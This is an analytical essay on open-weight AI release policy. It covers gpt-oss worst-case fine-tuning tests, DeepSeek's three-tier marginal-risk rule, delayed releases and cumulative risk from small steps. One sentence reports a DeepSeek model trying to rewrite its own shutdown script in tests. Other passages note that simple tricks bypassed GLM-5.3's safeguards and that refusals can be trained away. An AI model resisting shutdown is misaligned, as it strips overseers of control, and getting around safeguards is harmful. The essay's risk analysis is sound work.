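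Amodei also rejects the signatories' claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. Biology worries him most, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting a population takes years even when everything goes well. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines, which is good evidence that defence is slow but doesn't show whether a model could speed up an attack. The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not. Amodei wants tests to settle the question for each model, which is more cautious than assuming an answer from either the lack of serious harm so far or the fear that stronger models will cross a dangerous threshold.

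OpenAI's position is less clear. Ball, who works there, said he supports open models until they are too dangerous, which is the simplest version of the threshold view, but he didn't say how anyone would recognise that point. OpenAI signed the letter within days of his posts. It also publishes some weaker models and keeps its best ones closed, as if there were a threshold and its strongest models were above it. Commercial interest would lead it to do the same. IT之家 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic consider their models too powerful to open, and that keeping them closed also lets the companies set the price.

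### The fear of concentrated power

Other people worry more about who will control AI without open models than about what attackers will do with them. Sacks complained about a "duopoly", and the signatories warned about leaving critical technology in the hands of a few providers. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) makes the case for open models on behalf of political dissidents. He works with the Human Rights Foundation, which says it has equipped dozens of activists with AI assistants in the past year. Some have used them to build tools for organising protests safely and apps for the families of jailed dissidents.

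Gladstein argues that a company can read what a dissident asks a hosted model, and a government can then demand the records. He points to the companies' own transparency reports, which describe how they respond to such requests, so his concern has some well-documented precedent. A model running on the dissident's own computer leaves no such record with any company.

The privacy that protects her also protected Dougan from being cut off, so anyone who values protecting her has to accept some protection for people like him. Gladstein also concedes that models small enough for a phone aren't yet powerful enough to run the assistants that activists need. His case therefore calls for stronger open models than the ones with a long, uneventful record, and it depends on how much freedom those stronger models would protect. Nobody has measured that, but it would be wrong to treat it as zero for that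 reason.

| Who | Precedent | Other main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Meta and the other signatories | open-source software | lower costs, customers' control, defenders' needs |
| Little Tech Association | none | expected losses for small companies |
| Anthropic | slow vaccine development | weights can't be withdrawn or monitored |
| Dean Ball of OpenAI | none | expected danger of later models |
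| Gladstein | companies answering governments' requests for data | activists' current use |
| Lambert | quiet weeks after GLM-5.3 | attackers face other obstacles |
| House Homeland Security Committee | Huawei, ZTE and DJI | tests of GLM-5.3, dependence on Chinese suppliers |

Of these, only Lambert relied on what happened after an earlier language model was released, and he has become less sure of that argument. Arguments from precedent are common in discussions of GPT-2 but played a surprisingly small part in the dispute most likely to change policy.

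### Huawei as the opposite precedent

GLM-5.3 gave opponents of Chinese open models a stronger case than K3 had. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that its lax safeguards significantly increased the hacking abilities available to criminals, though they acknowledged that defenders could use the model too. The simple tricks that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against the protected Claude models they tested. The House Homeland Security Committee cites these findings in its November report and adds that someone could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

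The committee chairmen open with past warnings that people ignored and later regretted ignoring. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen describe a similar pattern with DJI's drones and expect the problem to be worse with open models, since a company can rename a model, adapt it and build it into other products without revealing where it came from.

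The chairmen picked two technologies that fit their argument, much as supporters of open release pick GPT-2 because it turned out harmless. The $5 billion is also the cost of removing the equipment, not a measure of any damage it did. Their example is most relevant to dependence on a supplier that might later raise prices or change its terms. Some current evidence supports that concern, since newer Chinese licences require certain large companies to negotiate separate agreements. The example has very little to do with whether a hacker or a terrorist could use the weights.

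Washington has so far not banned Chinese open models. The White House's AI framework left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that officials had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for copying from American models. Hugging Face could still run GLM-5.2 even though its developer Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, was already on the list. Listing a developer evidently does not stop Americans from using weights that are already public.

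In November, officials were discussing a milder measure, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Companies that use Chinese models would have to say so on their websites. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that Alibaba's Qwen powers its customer service agent. The aim is to embarrass companies into switching away from these models without imposing a restriction that would anger industry or Beijing. The measure might reduce the dependence that the House chairmen fear, but criminals would not comply with it.

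## Release rules that compare a model with those already public

The US government has not restricted open weights, so developers still decide which models to publish. Some defend a release by arguing that it adds little risk beyond that of models anyone can already download. Under a release rule based on this marginal risk, a developer compares a new model with public ones and publishes it if it is not much more dangerous. OpenAI reasoned partly in this way about gpt-oss in August 2025, and DeepSeek published a formal version of the rule on 3 December 2026.

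### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology or hacking. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. The card also examines whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Only the answer to this second question depends on what other companies have published.

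In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained private copies of the model to comply with harmful requests and perform as well as possible in each field, as a skilled attacker with millions of dollars of computing might. They compared these copies with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology they also compared them with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

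On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests, on which the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1-0528. It was usually the strongest of the open models, but mostly by small margins. Its clearest lead was on a new test of finding errors in laboratory procedures that aren't available online, but it still did worse than a strong human expert there.

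Gpt-oss scored below o3 on every hacking test, even after the extra training. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The training helped little because most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. They didn't run rival open models on these tests, so they checked only for biology whether gpt-oss added little to what was already public.

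Wallace and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, which contributed to the company's decision to publish. In the conference version of their paper (2026), they write that the results led them to believe that the "net new harm" is limited. This is a slightly stronger claim, because the tests measured what the model can do, not how many people would use it to hurt anyone.

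OpenAI did not retrain the open rivals, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That would make the comparison cautious, because gpt-oss would look more dangerous relative to the rivals than it is. The test of whether gpt-oss could reach High probably erred toward understating the risk, since a determined attacker might have better training data and tools than OpenAI used. Three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent.

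The public models available for comparison also changed during the assessment. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally ahead of it. Then Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss in biology. This let OpenAI say that its model would not significantly advance the state of the art, which would have been harder to say about the same model if OpenAI had finished the assessment a few weeks earlier.

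### DeepSeek's three tiers

Under its policy, DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest model anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through a programming interface, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company makes separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

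The results put the model in one of three tiers:

- L1 models are weaker than the best open model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat the best open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to its "red lines", the levels of risk it considers unacceptable, and take measures to reduce the risk. It must also consider releasing the model in phases.
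- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it documents a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

An ethics committee must approve the release of any L2 or L3 weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee will have at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, legal and product. DeepSeek may invite outside experts, but the company is essentially supervising itself. If the risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

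The three invented models below show how the tiers work. Higher scores mean more dangerous ability. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than a single number, so real cases will be less clear-cut.

| Area | Best open model | Best closed model | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 70 | 45 | 48 | 71 |
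| Manipulation | 55 | 65 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 35 | 38 | 30 |
| Average | 51 | 69 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Tier | | | L1 | L2 | L3 |

Model A scores below the best open model in every area, so DeepSeek could publish it after the standard checks. Model B needs the committee's approval because of its hacking score. Model C has the same average as Model A and the lowest hacking score of the three, but it scores slightly above the best closed model in biology, which puts it in L3. A rule based on overall rankings would have treated A and C alike. Distinguishing them is a strength of the policy, because a model below the frontier overall can still be the most dangerous one available in a single area.

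A model's tier can still depend on which test is used. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than leading closed models at finding software flaws but far lower at turning flaws into attacks. Under DeepSeek's rules, its score for finding flaws would have put it in L3, and its score for turning them into attacks would have put it in L2.

### What the tests leave out

DeepSeek's website and programming interface run its models with filters that don't come with downloaded weights. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that the company will therefore retest every model it plans to publish with the filters off. About a week before this policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

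Testing the model without its filters is a milder test than OpenAI's, because it leaves in place the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model. Anyone with the weights can train those refusals away, and accounts of the policy mention no attempt to fine-tune the model for harm.

Comparing models as their developers released them can miss a large part of what a release makes possible, because others can train the models further. GLM-5.3 is built on the same base as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from later training, as KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, points out in *GLM-5.3*. The score on ExploitBench more than doubled. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another group with Z.ai's skills and computing power could in principle have made much the same improvement. Few criminals have either, however, and OpenAI's extra training had barely improved gpt-oss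 at hacking a year earlier.

### Rules based on time

Some developers have delayed release as a safeguard. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model's hacking skills had developed faster than expected. It said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家. On 28 August, about when it had promised to publish the weights, it announced that anyone could download them.

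The benefit of the two weeks is less clear. Z.ai had reported more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects when it launched the model, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). Two weeks is very little time to repair them, judging by how slowly maintainers dealt with the flaws from Project Glasswing. If Z.ai meant to use the time to strengthen the model's refusals, it didn't succeed very well, since Anthropic's researchers later got past them with simple tricks. The evaluation could still have been worthwhile if a bad result would have stopped the release, but Z.ai does not seem to have said what result would have.

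xAI's practice is to publish models it has already replaced. Grok 2.5 came out seven months after DeepSeek's R1 and probably added very little to what attackers could do. Elon Musk's promise to publish Grok 3 by early 2026 has gone less well, since there seems to be no record of a release.

A rule based on age is easy to follow because it requires no tests. That may suit xAI, which received a failing grade in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. When open models trail closed ones by only three to seven months, a year-old closed model will usually be weaker than the best open one, and would then fall into DeepSeek's L1.

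The exceptions are the models people worry about most. If the lag stays as it is, open models will need about 13 months to match all of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. A rule that allowed release after one year would allow its weights to be published about a month before other open models caught up. That would add little risk if the forecast is right, but much more if open models fall further behind.

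### From monitoring to voluntary review

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act on it. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

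No single policy has replaced this advice. CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department, now does some of the monitoring when it tests models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed frontier models, but it does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says Washington "debated a ban and declined it".

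The result is close to what NTIA recommended, except that the government has not said what evidence would make it act. Oddly, the review also covers models that a company can still withdraw but leaves out open models, which it can't. This may be partly because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models and have little reason to volunteer for an American review.

### Ten small steps

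A rule that looks at one release at a time can approve every model in a series and still let the total risk keep growing. Suppose developers may publish any model that is at most 5% above the best public one on some invented scale of dangerous ability. The best public model starts at 100, and ten releases follow, each 5% above the last:

*100 × 1.05^10 ≈ 163*

Every release followed the rule, and the best public model is now 63% more capable. If serious danger begins at 150, the ninth release crosses that line, raising capability from 148 to 155. A developer who compared the ninth model only with the eighth would see nothing unusual in that step.

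Tests may not detect steps of this size. For example, two government reports in July gave GLM-5.2 slightly different scores on ExploitBench, and Wallace and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in some of their results spans several percentage points. Each developer could therefore honestly report no significant advance while the series advanced a great deal. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk because a series of open releases could reach High without any single clear jump.

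DeepSeek's L1 releases don't raise the maximum capability of open models, because by definition a stronger open model already exists. They could add risk in other ways, for example by being small enough to run on a laptop. L2 and L3 releases can raise that maximum, and the red lines are supposed to stop them from raising it too far. But DeepSeek has not set fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its strongest models, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the red lines have changed.

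Other companies can also loosen the rule. Suppose a rival publishes an open model that scores 66 for cyberattacks. Model B in the table scores 65, so it drops from L2 to L1, and DeepSeek can publish it without asking the committee. The rule therefore restrains DeepSeek only until the least cautious rival able to build such a model publishes one.

Comparing a model with those already public is a sensible way to decide whether to release Model B. Once the rival's model is public, keeping Model B private would prevent very little harm, so a rule that blocked it would have drawbacks and almost no benefit. Defenders can use the stronger models too, so a 63% rise in ability doesn't have to mean 63% more harm. But the comparison can't show whether the world would be better off if the whole series had stopped at the fifth model.

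### Fixed limits and other remedies

The most obvious remedy is a capability limit that doesn't change when rivals release models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model-evaluation group METR, analyses the policies of twelve developers, none of them Chinese. These policies set out capabilities that would pose severe risk and require new protections. OpenAI used a limit of this kind for gpt-oss, which had to stay below OpenAI's High capability level regardless of what other open models could do. In the invented series, a limit of 150 would have stopped the ninth release.

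The evidence for where to set a fixed limit is poor, and the company that sets the limit can also raise it. OpenAI may soon be tempted to do so, because Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach its High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace. OpenAI would then have to stop publishing such models, find protections that survive fine-tuning, or change its rule.

Another option is to freeze the baseline. Developers would compare every new model with the best one that was public on a fixed date, and could release it only if it exceeded that baseline by no more than an agreed amount. With an allowance of 25%, the invented series would end after four releases, because the fifth would reach 128. But a frozen baseline goes out of date, and after a few years the rule might forbid models no more capable than those already public.

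A developer could also compare its model only with models that somebody has properly assessed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the idea of "similarly safe or safer models", which METR (2025) includes in a template for companies' safety policies. This seems better than allowing comparison with any public model, since a model can be public because its developer never tested it. But this rule doesn't solve the problem of small steps unless the reference model stays the same.

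All of these remedies would work better if someone tracked the combined risk from all developers' releases, which no single developer has much reason to do. A government institute such as CAISI could test the best open models on the same tasks every few months and publish the trend. This would modestly extend CAISI's current work and be close to what NTIA envisioned.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

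The usual objection to limits is that one developer's restraint achieves little. Suppose five companies could each publish a model with some dangerous ability, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so in the next six months. If one of them decides not to, the chance that at least one of the others publishes is still 94%:

*1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 0.94*

Something like this happened with GPT-2, when two students released a comparable model while OpenAI was still holding back the full version. A company that holds back a model may also lose customers to competitors that release theirs. For this reason, Yicai's Chinese edition doubts whether AI companies will keep their voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

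The objection is strongest for models less capable than the best open one, which DeepSeek's policy restricts only lightly anyway. It is much weaker for L3 models. If a company could publish the first open model to match the leading closed ones, holding it back could preserve several months in which people can use that level of ability only through monitored services. The benefit depends on how defenders use that time.

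Restraint also has a larger effect when rivals follow comparative rules. If DeepSeek withholds an L3 model, the best open model stays at the same level, and another company with the same policy can't cite a DeepSeek release to justify its own. If all five companies in the example refused to be the first to publish without a safety margin, none could later say the ability was already public, but one company without such a rule would be enough to undo this.

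Governments could make that less likely, at least within their own borders. Stanford HAI notes that the Chinese government's support has played a substantial role in developing open models there, but is not guaranteed to continue. The government could therefore change the incentives for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba at the same time, which none of those companies can do alone.

A company acting alone might still discover a danger that nobody had noticed if it tests its models before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argued that DeepSeek's V3.2 was probably not dangerous but that the company should have tested it properly anyway, because models will eventually cross a dangerous threshold and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. It cites the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. People learned only after its release that it could produce child sexual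 abuse material, and copies kept circulating after the original was taken down. DeepSeek's new policy partly addresses this criticism by requiring tests before every open release, but it is too new to have a track record.
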